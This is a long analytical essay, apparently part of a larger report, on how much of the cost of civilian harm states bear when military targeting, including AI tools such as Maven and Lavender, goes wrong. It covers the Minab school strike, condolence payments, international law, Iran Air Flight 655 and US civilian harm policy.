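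Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 men in 204 Afghan villages for *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013). The villages were mostly Pashtun, the ethnic group from which the Taliban drew most of its support. Asking people in a war zone whether they back the Taliban is dangerous and can prompt false answers, so the researchers asked about policies such as prison reform. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that the Taliban supported the policy, told others that the international forces did, and mentioned no supporter to the rest. They then compared the answers to measure attitudes toward each side. Men who reported harm by international forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more. Men who reported harm by the Taliban did not show a matching increase in support for the international forces.

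The survey randomised the endorsements but not the harm, so villages that suffered more might have differed beforehand. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), by Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, provides a better test of cause and effect. In Vietnam, American planners used an algorithm to score the security of each hamlet, and the scores influenced where aircraft bombed. Because the algorithm rounded its results, almost identical hamlets could get different scores and different amounts of bombing. The bombing increased communist military and political activity.

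However, harming civilians does not always provoke more attacks. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that had not been shelled. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by about 24 per cent relative to the others. An army in that position might suffer no later harm from its carelessness, and might even benefit from it.

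The Afghan result gives a rough idea of the share of the harm that the fielding state bears. Suppose that one in 50 of the additional incidents kills one of the state's soldiers (an invented figure). Six incidents would then kill 0.12 soldiers on average. If both civilians in the original incident died, the state would bear about 6 per cent of the deaths. In the earlier worked example, a state started spending on safety once its share passed 4 per cent, so even a share this small could make some precautions worth buying.

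### Why the return should be weaker in an air war

All these studies concern wars in which the fielding state or its local partner was trying to control the population. Soldiers needed tips from villagers, and bereaved relatives could find a patrol to attack. In an air war against another state, the attacker may have no soldiers within the relatives' reach. It gets most of its intelligence from satellites, intercepted signals and spies, and the enemy government can conscript people whatever they think of the bombing.

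An attacker that mistakenly hits a school with a missile still suffers some harm itself. It has failed to hit a military target, and the deaths may strengthen the enemy's will to fight or turn an ally against the campaign. But an ally's reaction depends on its politics and on what it learns, while the loss of a village informant is immediate. The attacker may not even notice its mistake, since none of its people are there to see the damage. The Afghan estimates are therefore a poor guide to how much the United States was harmed by its own mistakes in Iran in 2026.

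### Moving risk from soldiers to civilians

A state can also choose to protect its soldiers in ways that endanger civilians. The sociologist Martin Shaw called this risk-transfer war in *The New Western Way of War* (2005). He argued that Western governments, fearing the political effect of their own casualties, had come to rely on air power and local allies. They accepted a way of fighting in which small massacres of civilians were accidental but predictable.

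NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo fits his description. NATO lost nobody in combat, partly because its aircraft usually stayed above 15,000 feet, out of range of many Serbian weapons. Human Rights Watch estimated in *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* (2000) that the bombing killed about 500 civilians. In one attack, pilots mistook a convoy of refugees for a military column. NATO then let some pilots fly lower to check their targets, which put the pilots in more danger.

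The usual reply is that better weapons can reduce the risks to both a country's own forces and foreign civilians. Britain's bomber crews lost about 55,000 men in the Second World War, and Allied bombing killed several hundred thousand German civilians. Both figures are far higher than those for Kosovo, even allowing for the difference in scale. Bradley Strawser adds in *Moral Predators* (2010) that drone operators are in no danger, so they can wait until they are sure rather than shoot first to save themselves.

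Both sides have a point, because users still decide how to use a technology that lowers both risks. A drone's operators can wait before firing, but they might not. Larry Lewis and Sarah Holewinski reported in *Changing of the Guard* (2013) that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. They recommended better training for drone crews, which suggests that the crews were not making full use of the drones' advantages.

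AI can also shift risk by detecting more possible threats to troops. In 2019, during a US special forces raid on the Syrian compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Project Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the ground commander then called in an attack, presumably to protect the raid. Barakat, a survivor, says the vehicle was carrying him and two friends home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody misjudged who was in it.

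### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Military Times reports that the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school had its own website by the time of the strike.

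The death toll is disputed. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Military Times had earlier reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, puts the toll above 170.

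On any of these figures, the direct cost to the United States was tiny compared with the value of the lives lost. At the earlier value of $10 million per life, 156 deaths are a loss of $1.56 billion. A Tomahawk costs around $2 million, or about 0.1% of that.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's account, reports that the main American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed a playground, sports markings and separate entrances. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but did so in a system that was not connected to the database.

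The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, says the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record.

Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, which left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and others reviewed the school's site and remained confident that it was military. The armed forces have an optional procedure, called target vetting, for rechecking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it. US Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had been cut from ten people to one, did not look at the site.

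Maven combined the intelligence and helped planners prioritize targets. People decided to strike, and no published evidence shows that Maven chose the school independently. But some military personnel had expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Palantir later added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject it.

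That improvement is some evidence that faults are sometimes fixed even when they kill only outsiders. But it may have been fairly cheap, and it also stops the armed forces from wasting missiles on buildings of no military value.

### Bad data or too much speed?

Many people with targeting experience blame humans and their records. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said the base had probably been on an American target list compiled over decades. Analysts had missed, or failed to record, public information about the school. Albergotti thinks AI probably would not have made this error, because it could have compared old and new satellite images or searched the internet. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it was almost certainly aimed at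 coordinates someone had supplied. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

On the other reading, the pace that AI made possible mattered more. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators named over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control. A reviewer who has a few minutes for each target and thinks the software has already checked the data has little reason to look for a school's website.

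The data failure is the better-supported cause of this strike. The record had been wrong for years, and earlier reviews, presumably less hurried, had not corrected it. A few more days might have changed nothing unless someone had used them to check recent images or public sources. But a faster campaign acts on more bad records each day, and Albergotti himself warns that automation could at worst make deadly errors on a large scale.

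It is harder to say whether the database was bad because the people at risk were Iranian. The United States also wasted missiles and lost surprise because of the outdated records, so it had its own reasons to replace them. The Patriot's identification system went unrepaired through years of failed exercises even though it endangered friendly pilots. The long delay at Minab resembles that case, and slow procurement could explain both.

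The Pentagon opened an inquiry into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, but the military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg that by October the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the report until after the elections of 3 November. A Pentagon official said the work was still under way. The government had not admitted that it carried out the strike, and the report was still unpublished at the end of November.

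By contrast, the Army had by then briefed the families of at least three of the six American soldiers who died in Kuwait the day after Minab. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that a general led the meetings and that one lasted about three hours. The families were frustrated with the answers, and the Army's investigation report is not public either, but the Army evidently felt it owed them an explanation.

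The Minab strike did cause political trouble for the government. More than 120 House Democrats and 46 Senate Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about it, and Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, cited it in a resolution to impeach Hegseth. Draft defence bills in both chambers would force the report's release. If officials delayed the report because they feared how voters would react, then that fear gave the government a reason to avoid harming Iranian children, and secrecy weakened that reason.

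### Maven's first years in Somalia

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi looks for the effect of AI over a longer period. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, published it with The Intercept in November 2026. The US military brought Maven to Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from the two years before and the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

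| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from more frequent strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 occurred because strikes became deadlier. The change in the last row is weak evidence because it is based on about 9 harmful strikes before and just over 30 after, and could easily be due to chance.

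The United States also changed its rules at almost the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that lower-level officers could now authorise strikes. These looser rules could have increased both strikes and deaths even without AI. They also applied during the last nine months of the "before" period, so it would be fairer to compare those nine months with the period after Maven arrived.

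The counts also have weaknesses. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019. Airwars later added thousands of sources, mostly local Somali media and social media, and closer monitoring may have picked up deaths that would once have gone unrecorded. The US military accepts that it has killed six civilians in Somalia over the whole campaign, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, while Airwars estimates up to 170.

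Shabibi concedes that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot isolate AI's effect. He reasonably concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm, but the figures do not show that it increased harm either. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures. The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

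The reasons for using Maven in Somalia may be more informative than the death counts. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson wrote that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high." The early models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, though that figure may not apply to Somalia, because drone footage from there had helped to train them. If low stakes for the United States were a reason to try the software there, Somalis bore part of the risk of testing it. But "operational risks" may mean mainly risks to American missions, and a quiet theatre is also a sensible place to test software if people check every detection.

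Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures concern the identification of objects in images, so they have little bearing on Minab, where the building was exactly where the database placed it.

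### Lavender in Gaza

Unlike the American cases, Israel's use of AI in Gaza has a reported error rate for the people the software marked as targets. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. They said a program called Lavender rated Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants and at its peak marked up to 37,000 of them. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the program about 90 per cent accurate, after which the army approved its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

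If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed had little or no connection to a militant group. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. No outsider has verified the 90 per cent figure or how much checking took place.

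Even a perfect list would have left most of the danger to civilians. The officers said commanders permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, often at his home. Suppose ten strikes each kill the marked man and five relatives, and one of the ten men is a civilian. The strikes kill 51 civilians. Correct identification would save only the wrongly marked man and his five relatives. The other 45 die in strikes that work as intended. Under the American definition, such deaths do not count as a software failure if the law allowed them.

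Israel's response to another mistake suggests how much the victims' nationality can matter. On 1 April 2024 its drones killed seven workers for the charity World Central Kitchen, among them British, Australian, Polish and American citizens. There is no public evidence that AI was involved. Several allied governments protested, and President Biden warned that American policy would depend on what Israel did to protect civilians and aid workers. Within four days the army had published its findings and dismissed two officers. Palestinian families had no comparable governments to speak for them. However, the charity had told the army its route in advance, which made the mistake unusually easy to prove.

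## Do compensation and international law make the responsible state pay?

Under the Foreign Claims Act, the family of a farmer abroad can claim up to $100,000, and sometimes more, if an American army truck runs him over. They can claim nothing if an American missile kills him because software mistook his tractor for a rocket launcher, since the Act excludes harm that results "directly or indirectly" from American combat. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, makes an exception for accidents and malfunctions of aircraft and their weapons on the way to or from a combat mission. A family could therefore probably claim if a fault made a drone drop its bomb on the flight home, but not if a fault made it attack the wrong house.

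For harm in combat, the armed forces may offer a condolence payment instead, but families have no right to one.

### How condolence payments work

GAO's *Military Operations* (2007), an audit of payments in Iraq and Afghanistan, describes the usual procedure:

1. Soldiers give the victim or a relative a claims card, or the family approaches the military.
2. A military lawyer or purchasing officer compares the family's account with the unit's own reports of incidents.
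3. If the harm came from combat, the Foreign Claims Act does not apply, and the lawyer considers a condolence payment.
4. The lawyer recommends a sum, with advice from trusted local people on what property is worth.
5. The commander decides, and the family collects the money at a military office or during a visit.

The usual payment for a death was $2,500, which was also the normal maximum. From April 2006, a general in Iraq could approve $10,000 in extraordinary cases. A family that lost two people and a car could receive up to $7,500, because the $2,500 limit applied separately to each person and to the car.

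The Pentagon reported making more than $29 million in condolence payments from 2003 to 2006, and about $1.9 million in solatia, which are similar token payments based on local custom. Condolence payments in Iraq fell from $21.5 million in fiscal year 2005 to $7.3 million in fiscal year 2006. Officers suggested reasons, such as fewer offensives and a larger role for Iraqi forces, but the Pentagon had not analysed the change. It also did not count the requests it refused, so nobody could work out a family's chance of being paid.

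Congress replaced this system in December 2019. Section 1213 of the defence act for 2020 allows up to $3 million a year for such payments anywhere in the world, including for harm caused by coalition partners. The Department of Defense's *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians* let authorised commanders approve up to $5,000 per victim, more senior commanders up to $15,000, and the head of a regional command larger amounts. The offer should normally come within 90 days.

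The regulations forbid using the money to compensate people for their losses. The money is mainly meant to win and keep local support, and under the regulations payments are expected to be rare in conventional warfare. The regulations also forbid payments to residents of a country whose population as a whole is at war with the United States, which might exclude the families of those killed at the school in Minab.

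The original law limited payments to people "friendly to the United States". Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International USA objected in The Intercept (2020) that the laws of war protect civilians whether or not they are friendly. Congress dropped the condition in 2021 and later extended the scheme to 2033, according to the *Reference Guide* from CIVIC, an advocacy group for civilians in war. Just Security, a legal website, has called for new regulations, but the Pentagon still cites the 2020 ones.

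### What the United States has paid recently

In 2019 the Pentagon made 611 payments worth $1,644,116, all but six of them in Afghanistan, according to Defense One (2020). More than 200 went to Afghans who were harmed while helping American forces, or to their survivors. Only 71 of the 611 were condolence payments, ranging from $169 to $35,000.

The payments then almost stopped. Stars and Stripes' *Democratic lawmakers slam Pentagon over its annual civilian casualty report* (2021) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged 23 civilian deaths in 2020 and paid nobody. CIVIC (2024) complained that the Pentagon had again made no payments in 2022, despite many requests from survivors.

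The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) acknowledges two deaths in 2024 and says payments were under consideration. It also describes an offer of payment to the families of two men killed in Iraq in 2023. The families replied that they wanted no further contact.

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, acknowledges in its next report, the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), that three air strikes on Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. It considers payment "not appropriate" in each case and gives no reason. For one strike, the numbers of killed and injured are swapped between the report's text and its table, so the total killed might be 132. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that the military was still assessing 15 other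 incidents in Yemen.

The pattern fits the purpose stated in the regulations. The United States paid most often in Afghanistan, where its soldiers needed villagers' cooperation, and paid nothing for the Yemen strikes, where it had no comparable force on the ground. Payments therefore tend to make the state bear more of the harm in places where it already has some reason to be careful, because it risks retaliation and lost cooperation there.

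Solatia came out of a unit's own operating funds, but section 1213 payments come from an account of the Secretary of Defense's office. So a section 1213 payment takes nothing from the budget of the unit that bombed the wrong house or the programme that bought faulty software.

### When a mistake breaks international law

The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, set out the rules of state responsibility in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make full reparation by restoring what was lost, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology.

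Suppose targeting software marks a bus as a missile launcher, an officer approves the strike and 20 passengers die. The state is clearly responsible for the officer's conduct, because it answers for its armed forces and the software is a tool they use. It is much harder to show that the strike broke the law. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets. If the army had tested the software properly and the officer had studied the available images, many lawyers would say that the strike was an honest and reasonable mistake that broke no rule. On that view, the state would owe the families nothing. If the officer had ignored a clear picture of the bus, the state would probably owe them compensation.

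Other lawyers argue that attacking a civilian object is a breach no matter how reasonable the mistake was. The more forgiving view, which excuses reasonable mistakes, works much like the negligence rule in accident law. It encourages care only if a court can find out what the army did and enforce the standard.

### Where victims can sue

The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. A government that wants to sue the United States there now usually needs a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction over the dispute, and the victims need a government willing to sue.

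If relatives sue in their own country, sovereign immunity generally prevents the courts there from judging another state's military actions. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that Italy had broken international law by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany. Immunity applied even though Germany admitted the acts had been unlawful.

The remaining option is to sue in the courts of the state that did the harm. In 1998 the United States used cruise missiles to destroy a medicine factory in Sudan that it had linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied any link and sued. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it raised a political question that judges should not decide.

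German courts reached a similar result after the Kunduz air strike of September 2009. A German colonel in Afghanistan called in American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, killing about 100 people, many of them civilians collecting fuel. Germany gave the affected families about $5,000 each without admitting liability. In 2016 its Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim for more, holding that the German law on officials' liability did not cover the armed forces' combat abroad and that the colonel could not have known civilians were there. The political consequences were much greater, as the former defence minister resigned from the cabinet and the country's top general lost his post.

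The Netherlands paid more after its F-16s bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015. The explosives inside caused a far larger blast than planners had expected, and at least 70 civilians died. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its role until 2019, after journalists had exposed it. It then set aside more than €4 million for rebuilding projects, or roughly €60,000 per death, but gave no compensation to individual families. Expecting to pay gives a state an incentive to take care, whoever receives the money, but a government that can hide its role for four years may reasonably expect to pay nothing.

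Courts sometimes make a state pay. In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for bombing a walled farmhouse in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007. The state had not adequately explained why it thought the farmhouse was a military target. If courts took the same approach to AI targeting, an army would have to keep records of why its software chose a target and what its officers checked.

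### Compensation for whole wars

The largest claims concern unlawful wars rather than single mistakes. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that Uganda had unlawfully invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, of which $225 million was for harm to people. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. The court thought Uganda was responsible for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. The $225 million also covers people who were injured, displaced or abused, so it comes to less than $22,500 per death. Uganda began paying that year, 23 years after Congo sued.

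Iraq paid far more for invading Kuwait in 1990. A UN commission distributed $52.4 billion, taken mostly from Iraqi oil revenue, and finished in 2022. The commission could collect this money because Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council controlled Iraqi oil exports. Russia has a veto on the council, so Ukraine needs another way to obtain compensation. A Register of Damage in The Hague began accepting claims in 2024 and had more than 80,000 by December 2025. That month 34 states and the European Union signed a convention to create a commission that would assess the claims. The convention needs 25 ratifications to take effect, and nobody had agreed who would fund the awards. The EU had frozen about €210 billion of Russian assets but had not made them available for compensation.

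Even if Russia eventually pays, this kind of liability may do little to make individual weapons safer. When a court awards one lump sum for a war, as in the Congo case, each mistake avoided does not reduce the sum by a clear amount. A state fighting lawfully would owe nothing under these schemes, however poor its software was.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

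The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But a sailor reported a military code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment set to the distance of the airport, which the Iranian air force also used, and picked up a military aircraft there. Other sailors reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship. The large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small screens and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

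The Vincennes sent repeated warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, and the rest did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The captain also had a reason not to wait, because a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired back.

The Navy's investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. They recommended changing how the displays showed altitude and how crews were trained in identification. The Navy also funded a long research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which tested clearer displays and better ways of training teams. The fleet adopted some of the training methods. No one's career ended over the incident. The defence secretary withdrew a proposed letter of censure for one officer, and the captain later received a medal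 for his time in command.

Compensation took much longer. President Reagan promised it on humanitarian grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet* (1989) reports that a year after the attack, the government offered $250,000 for each full-time worker and $100,000 for each other victim, while denying that international law required it to pay. Iran had already sued in the International Court of Justice under two aviation treaties. The court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* records that the United States challenged its jurisdiction, and that the two governments asked for a postponement in 1994 so they could negotiate.

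Iran and the United States settled in February 1996. In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States expressed "deep regret" and promised $61.8 million to the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. The agreement sets no legal precedent, and the court never decided whether the United States had broken the law. The Spokesman-Review reports rates of $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. These rates match the total if 164 of the victims were wage earners.

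The Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal (1996) recorded the whole settlement as $131.8 million, the figure often quoted for the case. American officials said $70 million of this settled unrelated banking claims. Iran's news agency said $30 million of the money was for the aircraft, which the Americans denied.

The Navy did not have to pay the families from its own budget either. The Department of Justice's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989) concluded that the money could come from a standing Treasury fund for legal judgments, partly because the Pentagon's claims laws excluded claims arising from combat.

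The Navy began its research on displays and training years before the settlement, so the payment cannot have been the main cause. Embarrassment may have contributed, and so may the Navy's concern for its own safety. A crew that misidentifies an airliner could also misidentify an American jet, as the crew of the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, later did.

Iran was later the defendant in such a case. In January 2020 its air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, and its investigators blamed a misaligned missile unit and human error. Iran offered $150,000 for each victim. Britain, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine, which had lost citizens or residents on the flight, sued it in the International Court of Justice in 2023.

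### How much of the cost do payments return?

A rough estimate of the borne share that comes from payment alone is

payment per death × chance of payment ÷ value of an American life saved

The usual payment in the mid-2000s was $2,500, or about $4,000 in today's money. If half of all deaths led to a payment, the expected payment per death would be $2,000, which is 0.02 per cent of the $10 million at which US agencies value an American life. The table applies the same formula to other cases, without adjusting recent sums for inflation.

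| Case | Payment per death | Assumed chance | Share from payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Afghanistan, mid-2000s | $4,000 | 50% | 0.02% |
| Lowest approval limit in the 2020 regulations | $5,000 | 50% | 0.025% |
| Yemen strikes, 2025 | $0 | n/a | 0 |
| The whole $3 million annual fund, divided among the 153 dead in Yemen | $19,600 | 100% | 0.2% |
| Iran Air Flight 655, Iranian victims | About $500,000 | 100% | 5% |

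The 50 per cent is a guess. The formula leaves out injuries, the military and political costs of killing civilians, and delay, which made the Iran Air settlement cheaper in real terms. It also assumes that the state minds losing a dollar in compensation as much as any other dollar. Some agencies value a life at more than $10 million, and using that figure would make every share smaller.

In the worked example, the state starts to buy safety work only when its share exceeds 4 per cent, and ordinary condolence payments fall far short of that. They also add little to other incentives. If the risk of retaliation already gave the state a 6 per cent share, it would spend about $8.1 million on safety, and payments worth another 0.025 per cent would add only about $83,000. Payments on the Iran Air scale would raise safety spending to about $20 million. The Iran Air settlement shows that a state can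 pay enough to affect its choices, but it came after another government had pursued the state in court for years over a famous disaster.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that an autonomous weapon could commit a serious violation of the law of war without any person having the intent needed for a war crime, and that the state should be responsible for it. Her later article, *War Torts* (2022), proposes an international system in which states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war.

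This would mean that a family had to prove only that the state's forces caused the harm, not that they were careless, which is especially difficult to prove when the evidence is classified software. Liability would also cover deaths that a commander foresaw and the law allowed, so it would discourage extra strikes as well as careless ones. If a state were certain to pay $1 million per death, it would bear 10 per cent of the loss. In the worked example, that would cut the expected harm by more than half, even if the state otherwise ignored foreign losses.

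Crootof's proposal would be politically difficult to adopt because it needs the agreement of the states that bomb most, which would owe the most. It also faces objections of principle. A state defending itself would pay for its accidents just as an aggressor would. Fear of large bills might lead commanders to expose their own soldiers to more danger, or discourage governments from intervening to stop a massacre. An enemy might place its forces among civilians partly to increase those bills, although it already has other reasons to do so.

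Putting a price on civilian deaths may also make them seem acceptable. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect in an experiment at Israeli day-care centres, described in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the extra time as a service they could buy. Lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Soldiers have much stronger reasons not to kill civilians than parents have to be punctual, so the effect may not carry over. But an official deciding whether to fund more software tests is far from the victims, and might find a $2,500 payment reassuring.

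Small payments can also weaken the incentive for care even if they don't change anyone's morals. Daniel Silverman found in *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020) that American condolence spending in Iraq reduced insurgent violence. This benefits soldiers and civilians, but it also means the state suffers less for its mistakes. Suppose payments cost the state 0.02 per cent of the harm and reduce its losses from retaliation from 6 to 5 per cent. Its total share falls, and in the worked example it would cut safety spending from $8.1 million to about $4.5 million.

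Larger payments would avoid this problem, but they would give governments more reason to deny that their forces had killed anyone. The Pentagon already decides for itself which deaths to acknowledge, and it initially reported none for 2022. A system of war torts would therefore need investigators who could inspect strike records and software logs without permission from the state that might have to pay.

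## Do civilian harm policies make armed forces take more care?

Through condolence payments, a state bears almost none of the cost of its mistakes. A government can also order its forces to take more care, without paying anyone or answering to a court. The United States has tried this since 2022 through its civilian harm mitigation and response programme, which placed specialists in the commands that plan its strikes.

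### What the specialists do

Suppose a command wants to bomb a building it believes is a militia headquarters. According to ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, the specialists should already have mapped where civilians live and gather nearby, and updated the no-strike list, which names schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not attack. Fadel and Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, describe how analysts then watch who goes in and out, and consider whether a smaller bomb would do. A red team, whose job is to argue against the plan, looks for signs that the building is something else. After the strike, an assessment cell collects reports of civilian deaths, works out what went wrong and passes the lessons to trainers and planners.

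The commander still decides whether to strike, but in the care model the specialists can affect that decision in two ways. They give foreign deaths more weight, because somebody on the staff now has to answer for them, and this raises β just as moral concern does. They also make care easier, since a commander with an up-to-date map of hospitals can avoid one with almost no extra effort.

The second effect can reduce harm even if nobody's attitude changes. In the earlier worked example, a state with a 4 per cent share of the harm spent nothing on safety. If each dollar of safety work became twice as effective (k = 0.1 instead of 0.05), the state would spend about $7 million, and the residual harm would fall from $500 million to $250 million.

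Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the most sensitive American raids and strikes, had a three-person civilian harm team. The commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, ordered reviews of strikes that had killed civilians by mistake and used the findings to change procedures. This account comes from Wes Bryant, who worked with the team from the programme's central office and later lost his job there, so he has reason to present the programme favourably.

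### The 2022 plan and how far it got

In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. That strike and a *New York Times* investigation of other air strikes led Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, to issue the programme's action plan a year later. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of fiscal year 2025. One objective was to reduce mistaken identification and the cognitive biases behind it, such as seeing what one expects to see. Others covered training, investigations, a database of incidents and work with allies.

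A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 turned much of this into standing policy. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened the same year, trained staff and studied past mistakes. Congress had written the centre into law, so the Pentagon cannot close it on its own.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, although an appendix to the same report lists only six as mostly complete. The label "mostly complete" was generous, because an objective earned it if more than half its actions were complete or mostly complete, and an action could count as mostly complete when most of the offices responsible were only on track.

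Only three of ten commands could show that they had even partly covered the civilian environment in their operational plans. The steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. Testers had also found the database unusable. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior military officer, disputed the criticism of the committee, but the inspectors said it offered no new evidence.

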